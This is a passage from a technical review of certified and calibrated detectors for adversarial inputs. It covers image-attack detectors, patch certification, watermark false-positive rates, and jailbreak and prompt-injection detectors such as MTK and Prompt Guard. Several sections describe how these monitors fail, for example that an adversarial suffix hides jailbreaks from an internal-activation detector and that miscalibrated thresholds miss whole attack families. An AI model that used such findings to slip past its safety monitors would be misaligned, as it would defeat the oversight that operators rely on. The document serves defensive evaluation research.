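The false positive rate was 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on ImageNet. The adaptive attack pushes the image as deep as possible into the wrong class. On ImageNet, it changed the label of 14.1% of images and evaded the detector on 12.6% of those, so it succeeded on 1.8% of all images. It is not designed to mislead the defender's search, as a better attack might be.

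A more thorough search raised the certified shares under adaptive attack to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on ImageNet. It took about two and a half times as long and added one or two percentage points to the false positive rate.

The certified share deserves less weight than its name suggests. An operator cannot check whether the estimate of L was large enough, because the check requires the original image, which the researchers had but an operator does not. The condition also applies to only one altered image at a time. When it holds, it implies that the detector refuses that image, which the researchers could already see, but it implies nothing about other alterations of the same original. The SortNet result, by contrast, covers every label change within the budget before anyone attempts an attack.

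In tests, the method does well at small budgets. A second version of the detector also measures how far the image lies from a nearby point with a high margin. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, this version caught all attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 0.1 with 3.6% false positives, while A²D caught 89.5% with 11.2% false positives. This budget is so small that changing a single pixel value by 25 steps uses it up.

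Larger budgets need a classifier with larger margins. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 0.5, the second version of the detector rejected 93.6% of harmless images. Training the classifier on attacks lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

### Alarms that are always true

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues presented the Certifiable Taboo Trap in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020). According to Zhang and colleagues, it offers the opposite guarantee, because it certifies that any input it flags is adversarial but may miss attacks. In a taboo trap, the defender trains the network so that its internal activations on the training data stay within chosen limits. The detector flags an input that pushes an activation past its limit.

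*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* claims to guarantee detection of adversarial inputs for certain L∞ sizes, where the L∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the input. The guarantee concerns missed attacks and assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements don't fit their description either. A detector whose alarms were all true would have a false positive rate of zero, but they measured 1.1% to 1.6% on handwritten digits and 3.0% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Against a standard attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, the looser version of the trap caught only 70.3% of attacks and the stricter one only 49.9%. These misses don't refute the original claim, because it concerns the L∞ norm and Zhang and colleagues measured the attacks with the L2 norm.

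Proving that a detector never raises a false alarm would require an exact description of all harmless images, to show that none of them reaches the threshold. Nobody has such a description for photographs. Limits that hold on the training images support only a statistical inference about new images.

### Correct or flagged

A guarantee that covers the classifier and detector together can limit both kinds of error. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami et al., 2021) adds an "abstain" option to the classifier's list of classes and extends interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible scores through the network. The method certifies an image if it proves that no permitted alteration can make a wrong class score higher than both the correct class and "abstain".

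On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, the proof covered at least 36.4% of test images. The system classified 44.4% of images correctly without an attack. When the limit was 16 steps, the proof covered at least 32.1%, and the system classified 33.6% correctly without an attack. At the larger limit, almost every image the system classifies correctly also has a proof, but these are only a third of the test images.

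These low figures are roughly what one would expect from certified classifiers that have no detector at all. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why with a short argument about any system that can either label an image or refuse it:

1. Suppose the system is robust on an image x at distance ε. It gives x the correct label, and it either refuses or correctly labels every version within ε.
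2. An attacker alters x by at most ε/2 and submits the result.
3. If the system accepts the altered image, its label is correct, by step 1. If the system refuses, a search looks for any point within ε/2 of the altered image that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x is such a point.
4. Whatever point the search finds lies at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The system accepts it, so its label is correct, again by step 1.

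Combining the system with a search for an accepted point near the given image produces a classifier that never refuses. This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every image where the original system was robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier is usually too slow to be practical, because the search is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network.

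### Using the reduction to check published claims

Tramèr turns this theorem into a test of published detectors by adding the empirical premise that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it unlimited computing time at inference. The main obstacle to robustness appears to be a shortage of training data, since classifiers trained on attacks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no data beyond what the detector used. A claim of robust detection at distance ε should therefore surprise a reader as much as a claim of equally robust classification at ε/2.

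Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he estimated the share of images handled robustly by subtracting the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 budget of 4, which leaves 56%. The best classifier he knew of handled 10% of images robustly at a budget of 2. For another detector, the claimed share was 75% at a budget of 2.9, while the best classifier achieved 30% at half that budget.

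For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a more robust classifier than any known in 2021, though the margin was sometimes small (7% against 5% in one case). The most obvious failure was a claim about handwritten digits at a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace one digit with another.

Tramèr's explanation is that most of the developers tested only fixed attacks, and that the few who tried adaptive attacks probably used ones that were too weak. The reduction is useful here because it can cast doubt on a claim before anyone designs an attack to break it.

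The argument does not prove that any of the 12 claims is false. A detector might contain a breakthrough in classification that its developers hadn't noticed, though this is unlikely for simple statistical tests on a network's activations. Robust detection could also still be possible and have advantages over classification. A detector could cover twice the distance that a classifier can, and run quickly where the equivalent classifier would take impossibly long. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer who claims only to stop crude attacks, because step 1 has to hold for every version of the input within ε.

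The empirical premise is weaker for certified systems because unlimited computing time would help a defender, who could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. The published figures still match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a certified classifier that covered 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4 steps, and compares it with the 37% he gives for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector at 8 steps.

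A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. If an altered image within ε of the original had a wrong label and passed this check, the midpoint between the two images would have the same wrong label. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is correct.

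The same reasoning can halve the threshold of the Lipschitz detector. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, if an original has a margin above 0.3, any wrongly labelled version of it has a margin below 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 catches it. On SortNet, this would lower the false positive rate at a budget of 1.0 from 95% to 58.5%, the rate measured at a budget of 0.5. The guarantee would then cover only the 41.5% of originals that the detector accepts. An attacker who started from a refused original might produce a wrongly labelled version that the detector accepts.

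### Patches, and alarms that an attacker provokes

Tramèr's argument doesn't extend to adversarial patches, because step 4 relies on adding distances. If the attacker changes one small square and the search changes another, the result differs from the original in two squares, and no single patch of the permitted size could cover both.

Certified patch detectors often use a set of masks chosen so that any permitted patch would lie entirely under at least one of them. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "stop sign", both unmasked and under each mask. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the unmasked label to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch, which makes the masked photograph identical to the original under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it "stop sign". Because the masked and unmasked labels differ, the detector raises a warning. The defender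 can therefore prove detection for any original that gets the same label under every mask.

This proof does not rule out attacks that trigger warnings. A patch that fails to change the overall label may still change the reading under a mask that doesn't cover it, which triggers a warning. If a car stops whenever its sign reader gives a warning, an attacker can stop the car with a sticker that only triggers the warning.

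*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guarantee against this, called unwavering certification. The system is guaranteed to return the label of the unaltered image and give no warning, whatever the attacker puts inside the patch. The method combines two "recovery" defences, which are designed to return the right label despite a patch.

One type of recovery defence classifies many small pieces of the image separately and returns the label with the most votes. Suppose five pieces are classified as "panda" and none as "cat". If a patch can touch at most two pieces, the attacker can only change the count to three against two, so the label stays "panda". In general, the label is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of pieces a patch can touch.

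Another type of defence applies the masks in pairs. If the classifier gives an unaltered image the same label under every pair of masks, the defence provably returns that label whatever the patch contains. Recovering a label is again more demanding than detection, which needs agreement only under single masks.

CrossCert returns the first defence's label and checks it against the second. In outline, two conditions on the unaltered image support the two guarantees:

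- If each defence provably recovers the label, and both give the same one, then no patch can make them disagree. The system keeps the label and stays silent.
- If no patch position allows an attacker to push both defences to the same wrong label, then any wrong label from the first defence produces a disagreement. The system gives a warning.

With vision transformers, Zhou and colleagues achieved unwavering certification for up to 78.75% of images on CIFAR-10, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 44.68% on ImageNet. For more than half of the ImageNet images, they could not rule out that a patch would at least cause a warning. Their system certified detection for slightly fewer images than ViP, the best rival detector, which has no unwavering guarantee. An operator whose alarms lead to human review might reasonably prefer ViP, while one whose alarms stop a vehicle has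 more reason to accept certified detection on fewer images.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Any robustness certificate for a classifier can also serve as a detector. The operator computes the certificate for the received image, accepts the image if the certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the label, and refuses it otherwise. If an attacker has changed the label, the original image is within the budget and has a different label, so the proof fails. With randomized smoothing, this takes a lot of computation because the classifier must run on many noisy copies of each image.

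Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the proof for each image with a proxy certificate, a rule that takes little compute. The rule might accept an image when the classifier's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. They choose λ so that the rate of false approvals, in which the rule accepts an image whose label the attacker has changed, is at most α on average over future inputs.

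The defender calibrates the proxy on harmless images only. If the full certificate proves that an original image is stable, no permitted alteration can change its label, so that image cannot lead to a false approval. The defender can therefore compute the full certificate once for each calibration image and count the images that the proxy accepts but the full certificate does not.

An attacker can also alter an image to make the proxy more likely to accept it, so the defender has to calibrate to a stricter limit. The worst-case formula from randomized smoothing gives that limit as Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) for a budget r. For α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and about 0.013% at r = 1.0. Conformal methods can't reach limits below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration images, so the defender would need about 7,500 of them at r = 1.0. This helps explain why the method works best at small budgets.

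Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the proxy with randomized smoothing on ImageNet at r = 0.14 and α = 5%:

| Method | Images certified | Classifier runs per image | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | for each image |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | on average |
| Proxy, with smoothing for images it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | on average |

The proxy takes one run instead of 1,950. Both methods need another 50 runs to determine the image's label by majority vote. Used alone, the proxy reduces total computation by a factor of 39 but certifies 14 percentage points fewer images than smoothing. With smoothing as a fallback, the proxy certifies slightly more images than smoothing alone, because it accepts some for which smoothing has no proof.

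The bound on false approvals is stronger than an ordinary conformal bound on missed attacks, which would require future attacks to resemble past ones. The bound on false approvals holds even if the attacker knows the model and chooses any alteration within the budget. Only the unaltered original has to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

An attacker who chooses the original breaks that assumption. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 banned pictures and wants a content filter to accept some of them. Even if these pictures were typical of the calibration data, a 5% limit would allow 50 false approvals on average. The attacker can look for those 50 on a copy of the system and submit only them, so nearly every submission could succeed. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its small chance of error comes from the defender's random noise and applies to every image, however the attacker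 selected it.

The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if an attacker altered every input and the proxy still accepted 56% of them, up to 9% of the accepted images could have a changed label. Like other marginal guarantees, the bound holds only on average over calibration sets and classes of images.

Repeated attempts weaken it further because the system draws fresh noise for each query, so an attacker can resubmit the same altered image and may get a different result. If the proxy falsely approves an image 5% of the time, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one approval. An operator could prevent this by limiting repeated submissions, but the certificate doesn't require a limit.

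## False alarms when attacks are rare and traffic changes

A hypothetical detector examines one million inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks, and its operator has correctly proved that it flags at most 1% of harmless inputs. If it flags exactly 1%, the operator receives 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The bound holds and nobody has tampered with the calibration set, but the people who investigate the alarms will spend nearly all their time on harmless inputs.

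### The share of alarms that are real

If a share b of inputs are attacks, and the detector has a true positive rate d and a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

With b = 0.01% and d = 90%, one million inputs produce:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
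| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Better detection hardly helps. At a false positive rate of 1%, catching all 100 attacks would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces one million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a monitor that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, only about 2% are real, and the monitor raises 100 false alarms a day if ten records count as one event. A security officer might have time to check that many, but Axelsson expected the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. He had no measurements of how officers behave, and his intrusion figures were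 assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to any rare attack.

When a detector raises no alarm, it is almost always right, but mostly because attacks are rare. In the first example, the detector passes roughly 990,000 inputs, including ten attacks, so about 99.999% of the inputs it passes are benign. For a detector that never raised an alarm, the figure would be about 99.99%.

A false positive bound is therefore most useful as a limit on workload. A bound of 0.01% means at most 100 false alarms per million harmless inputs on average, whatever attackers do. It doesn't determine what share of alarms are real, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks fell from 100 a day to 10, that share would drop from 47% to 8%.

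Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. To have a 90% chance of passing this test, a detector would need an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 280,000. The 30,000 cases must also resemble the traffic the detector will process, and tests of prompt detectors show how easily this condition fails.

### Thresholds that fail on other traffic

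Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors that inspect a language model's internal signals, and a fifth, windowed perplexity, that measures how improbable a prompt's wording is. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, the detector MTK stayed close to 5% when they checked it with the model Llama-2. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages:

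| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Each threshold came from only 200 prompts, so chance could explain realised false positive rates up to about 9%, but most of these rates are higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false positive rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Thresholds from ToxicChat also transferred better than thresholds from Dolly to WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

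MTK shows one way such a mismatch can arise. It scores a prompt by comparing its activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 hostile stored prompts, and 300 of the harmless ones come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact overlaps, but new Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low.

The same thing happens with prompt injection. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three detectors at a nominal rate of 1%, using 399 harmless prompts that users might type directly. He then kept those thresholds for other kinds of harmless input:

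| Harmless inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts containing trigger words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The last row uses NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". ProtectAI-v2 flagged nearly half of them. ProtectAI-v2 also did well on the jailbreak collection and badly on emails and tables, while the smaller Prompt Guard did the reverse, so results on one set of unfamiliar inputs would not have predicted results on the other.

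A threshold can also become too strict. Biswas asked a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each input contained an injection and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score. With the threshold fixed in the same way, this judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. It also missed 80.5% of documents containing instructions meant to take over the protected model's output, even though its AUROC on them was 0.91. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks while keeping false alarms within the nominal 1% limit.

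### What detection remains at a low false positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the detectors on ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's realised false positive rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell. The linear probe's true positive rate, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged far too many harmless prompts.

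The averages hide large differences between kinds of attack. With MTK recalibrated to 5%, the true positive rates include:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix to the request) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves a jailbreak template) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
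| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but catches only one attack in 500. Most SAA prompts score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. On Llama-2, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would increase SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%. A small error in the threshold can therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all of an attack family or almost none.

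The suffix itself seems to hide the attack from MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues applied the SAA construction to 850 different harmful requests, and MTK detected 0.7% of them on Llama-3. When they removed the suffix and kept the request, MTK detected 96.9%. These were published attacks that nobody had adapted to evade MTK.

At a 1% limit on false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK on Llama-3 caught 17.4% despite an average AUROC of 0.962. Running at exactly that limit on the million inputs in the first example, the best of these detectors would raise about 42 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at the same limit, but few attacks of most other kinds. An operator could run it alongside an internal detector, but would have to divide the 1% between them, because two detectors that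 each flag 1% of harmless prompts may together flag 2%.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found a similar gap between how well a classifier ranks prompts and how many attacks it catches at a low false-positive rate. One of its test sets combines 339 injections with 339 NotInject prompts. On that set, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an average AUROC of 0.92 and caught 23% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. DeBERTa, a larger classifier based on a language model, had a lower AUROC of 0.88 but caught 35%. DeBERTa's detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over three training runs, so it could easily catch fewer injections than the simple classifier in another experiment.

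LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool built on the same ProtectAI model that Biswas tested, caught none of these injections at a 1% false positive rate and only one at 5%. This is consistent with Biswas's results, because the model flagged 46% of NotInject prompts at Biswas's threshold, and a threshold high enough to let those prompts through also lets the attacks through. On a more conventional set of injections and harmless prompts, LLM Guard caught 33% of injections at a 5% false positive rate. These figures are optimistic, because the thresholds for these low false positive rates were set on the same harmless prompts used in the test.

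### Scores that resemble probabilities

Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1, which users may read as probabilities. "Calibration" has a second meaning here, which is that the scores match actual frequencies. For example, 20% of inputs with a score of 0.2 should be attacks. The usual way to measure calibration error is to group inputs with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

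Biswas computed this error for the larger Prompt Guard on 778 harmless documents and 60 documents with scams or misinformation inserted. The error was 0.062 for all 838 documents but 0.907 for the 60 attacks alone, because their average score was only 0.093.

A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have a pooled error of 0.072, the share of attacks in this collection. On traffic with 100 attacks per million inputs, its pooled error would be 0.0001, although it would miss every attack. Biswas proves more generally that if m attacks among N inputs receive scores near zero, they add at most m/N to the pooled error. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive to missed attacks as attacks become rarer.

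The figure of 0.907 can also be misleading. At a threshold of 0.004, the larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of these attacks but also had 14.5% false positives. The attacks' average score implies that it caught at most 19% at a threshold of 0.5. A low score for an attack may also be correct as a probability. If one attack looks exactly like 99 harmless documents, a perfectly calibrated detector gives all 100 a score of 0.01, and its error on the attack alone is 0.99.

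Biswas mainly argues that detectors classify the attacks they miss as benign with near-certainty. He averages one minus the score over the missed attacks and gets at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to measure. However, a missed attack must score below the detector's threshold, and his thresholds for the three detectors are 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. The average therefore could not have fallen below about 0.97, so its stability comes mostly from where he set the thresholds.

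*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* attributes much of the poor detection at low false positive rates to badly calibrated scores, but it includes no dedicated test of this. Better calibration can help an operator choose a threshold or interpret a score. But converting scores to probabilities without changing their order does not affect the true positive rate at a given false positive rate.

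### Malware that changes over time

Malware changes gradually as its creators try to evade detection. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. The full dataset had 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps. The main performance measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of alarms that are real. Without updates, the detector became worse than random in under a year.

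Transcendent, which builds on an earlier system called Transcend, uses conformal p-values to decide when to reject a detector's predictions. When the detector labels an app malicious or harmless, Transcendent compares the app with past apps of that class and computes a p-value. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the prediction and quarantines the app for further analysis. While new apps resemble old ones, very low p-values should be rare, so an increase in them suggests that exchangeability has failed.

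This reverses the usual role of conformal methods, which assume exchangeability to bound an error rate. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps during calibration. The system has no guaranteed error rate on later apps, but two of its three versions kept the F1 score on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Over all four years, one of them averaged 0.83, compared with 0.48 without rejection.

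The original Transcend looked promising partly because its evaluation was easier. That evaluation simulated change by joining two separate collections of apps, which made the shift much sharper than the natural one. The full method also needs a lot of computation because it retrains the detector once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data, compared with 11.5 hours for their fastest version.

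Rejection moves work to human analysts. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But their dataset averages only about 142 apps a day, so Transcendent rejected nearly one in five. At that rate, a service receiving a million files a day would have to quarantine more than 180,000. About 10% of the apps in the dataset were malicious, and the same detector would have a much lower F1 score where attacks are rare.

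They also conclude that in two versions every rejected prediction would have been wrong, because the F1 score on rejected apps was zero. This doesn't follow. A score of zero means that the detector caught none of the rejected malware, but F1 ignores harmless apps that are correctly passed, so the detector may have labeled some of the rejected harmless apps correctly.

Most of the change was in the malware. The system rejected a fairly stable share of harmless apps, but the share of malware it rejected varied with the detector's loss of performance.

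### A theoretical rate that failed

Watermark detectors appear to need no calibration set, because their designers think they know how harmless text will score. A watermark identifies text as written by a particular language model. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) select a "green" list of, for example, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model favours green tokens. The detector flags text with too many of them. In text written without the key, each token should have a one-quarter chance of being green, and designers can calculate a false positive rate from that probability.

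In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) checked this calculation on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten secret keys. Earlier researchers had used only about 500 unmarked texts. The measured false positive rates were much higher than the theoretical ones, for two reasons.

The usual calculation approximates the exact distribution of the count with a normal curve, which is inaccurate for very rare events. A text of 256 tokens should contain 64 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. For a nominal false-alarm rate of one in a million, the normal curve gives a threshold of 97 green tokens, but the exact binomial probability of reaching 97 is about 3.5 in a million. At a nominal rate of 1%, the two calculations nearly agree, so a test on a few hundred texts would not reveal the error.

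Repetition causes the larger errors. When a phrase recurs, the same preceding tokens select the same green list, so the detector counts one coincidence several times. Suppose the 256 tokens consist of 64 distinct combinations of a token and those preceding it, each occurring four times. The expected number of green tokens is still 64, but the standard deviation doubles. A threshold two nominal standard deviations above the average then flags about 16% of such texts instead of 2.3%. Fernandez and colleagues found a list-like human-written text to which the standard test gave a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

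They fixed the detector by using exact distributions and counting each combination of preceding and current tokens only once. The measured false positive rates then matched the theoretical ones, except that they were slightly higher when the green list did not depend on the preceding tokens. *ByteMark* (2026) shows that the problem varies by language. With a nominal rate of 2.28%, counting every repetition gave false positive rates of 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German.

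Another approach is to set a higher threshold for repetitive texts. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves a bound for any fixed text, based on how often its tokens repeat. The proof assumes nothing about how people write, because the only randomness is in the choice of green list. But the bound is too loose for short texts. For a text of 256 different tokens, with a 1% limit on false alarms and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the formula puts the threshold nearly 40 standard deviations above the average. A text made entirely of green tokens would be only 28 standard deviations above the average, so the detector could never raise an alarm.

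A conformal threshold would avoid assumptions about green tokens, but a nominal false-alarm rate of one in a million would require 999,999 harmless texts. The theoretical calculation avoids collecting those texts, though Fernandez and colleagues needed a million tests for each setting to check it.

### Recalibrating, grouping and monitoring

An operator can restore the false positive bound by recalibrating on recent traffic, as long as the next inputs resemble the new calibration set. The operator has to collect a new set whenever traffic changes. For a 0.01% limit, the stronger guarantee requires about 30,000 recent harmless cases each time.

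Recent traffic also contains attacks. If 100 inputs per million are attacks, a random sample of 30,000 unlabelled inputs contains about three. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the conformal threshold is the third-largest calibration score, so three high-scoring attacks could determine it. False alarms would stay within the limit, but the detector would miss every attack that scored no higher than the lowest of the three. The operator therefore needs to check the highest-scoring calibration cases by hand, even if nobody has planted attacks in the sample.

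Separate thresholds for each kind of input, which Vovk suggests, also help when the mix of traffic changes. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1% of direct prompts and 39.7% of harmless documents. With a single threshold, the overall false alarm rate would therefore rise from 1% to 4.9% if documents grew from none of the traffic to a tenth of it. A separate threshold for documents would prevent this. But each group needs its own calibration set, so ten groups with a 0.01% limit would need about 300,000 cases in total. The operator must also be able to identify an input's group before seeing the result. Grouping inputs by source is safer than grouping them by wording, because an attacker can choose the wording.

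Changing the detector to catch a type of attack it detects poorly may make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored hostile prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then recalibrated the detector. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

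When attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false, so an operator can monitor the realised false alarm rate by counting alarms. At a nominal rate of 1%, a detector that receives a million inputs a day raises an average of about 10,000 alarms. If inputs are independent, the daily count varies by about 100 around that average, so a rise in the rate from 1% to 1.1% would be obvious within a day. In practice, the count may vary more because thousands of copies of the same newsletter can arrive together.

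A change in the false positive rate takes longer to detect when the rate is low or the service handles few inputs. A service with 1,000 inputs a day and a false positive rate of 0.01% expects one false alarm every ten days, and its operators would need about three months to notice that the rate had doubled. At such low rates, real attacks can also make up much of the alarm count, so the operators have to investigate each alarm before counting it as false.

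An operator can learn little about missed attacks by counting alarms. In the first example, the 990,000 inputs that raised no alarm include ten missed attacks, and an analyst who inspected 1,000 of those inputs at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. If malware changes while harmless apps stay much the same, as Barbero and colleagues found, the false positive rate can look acceptable for months while detection fails. To notice this, the operator has to keep testing the detector on new attacks discovered by other means.

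## Bounds on missed attacks when the attacker adapts

An operator who keeps collecting newly discovered attacks can also calibrate on them, which limits misses instead of false alarms. With 99 past attacks and a 5% limit, the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest attack score. A new attack then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, provided it is exchangeable with the 99. Luo and colleagues bounded missed grasp failures this way, and Sandireddy bounded missed fires.

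Missed detections are harder to bound in security for two reasons. First, attacks are scarcer than harmless cases, and the collected ones are a biased sample because somebody had to notice them. If a detector catches 90 of 100 attacks a day and the operator calibrates on those 90, the current threshold appears to miss nothing, although it misses 10%. Second, the bound holds only if the next attack resembles the collected ones, and its creator may be working to make it different.

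### A certificate for an instructed judge

A language model that judges prompts may answer only "block" or "allow", which leaves no score to calibrate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, therefore choose among instructions to the judge instead of among thresholds. Three numbers define their guarantee:

- α is the highest missed-attack rate the operator accepts.
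- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky draw of calibration data.
- ε is the most by which the chosen instruction's pass rate on harmless inputs can fall short of the best certified instruction's.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified instruction misses at most a fraction α of attacks, and the chosen instruction's pass rate is within ε of the best.

The miss rate is limited by a Clopper-Pearson bound, calculated from misses on held-out attacks instead of false alarms, and an instruction passes if its bound is at most α. CPS, the simpler of the two procedures, generates 20 candidate instructions. Because one of them might pass by chance, it divides the permitted failure probability by 20. With 200 attacks, α = 10% and a permitted failure probability of 10%, an instruction tested alone can miss up to 14 attacks and still pass, but each of 20 candidates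 can miss at most nine.

The bound on ε is much looser. With 20 candidates, 200 harmless cases and a further 10% failure probability, ε is 24 percentage points. The bound also doesn't limit the false positive rate, because it only compares certified instructions with each other. An instruction to block everything would pass certification because it would miss no attacks.

The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites its instructions in response to earlier certification results, so the instructions could overfit to the attacks in the certification set. To prevent this, CRISP limits the information it gets from that set. It first computes a bound from the training attacks and rejects the instruction if that bound exceeds α. Otherwise, it compares the bound with one from the certification set. If the training bound is more conservative, CRISP uses it and gets no further information. If not, CRISP receives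 a rounded estimate, which uses up part of a limited budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures at δ = 10% on BIPIA, in which hostile instructions hide in ordinary documents, and on Deepset, a collection of direct injections and jailbreaks. CRISP's results on fresh test data were:

| Limit on misses | Judge | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: false positives | Deepset: missed | Deepset: false positives |
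|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | gpt-4o-mini | 2% | 42% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | gpt-5.4-mini | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | gpt-4o-mini | 11% | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| 20% | gpt-5.4-mini | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| 30% | gpt-5.4-mini | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

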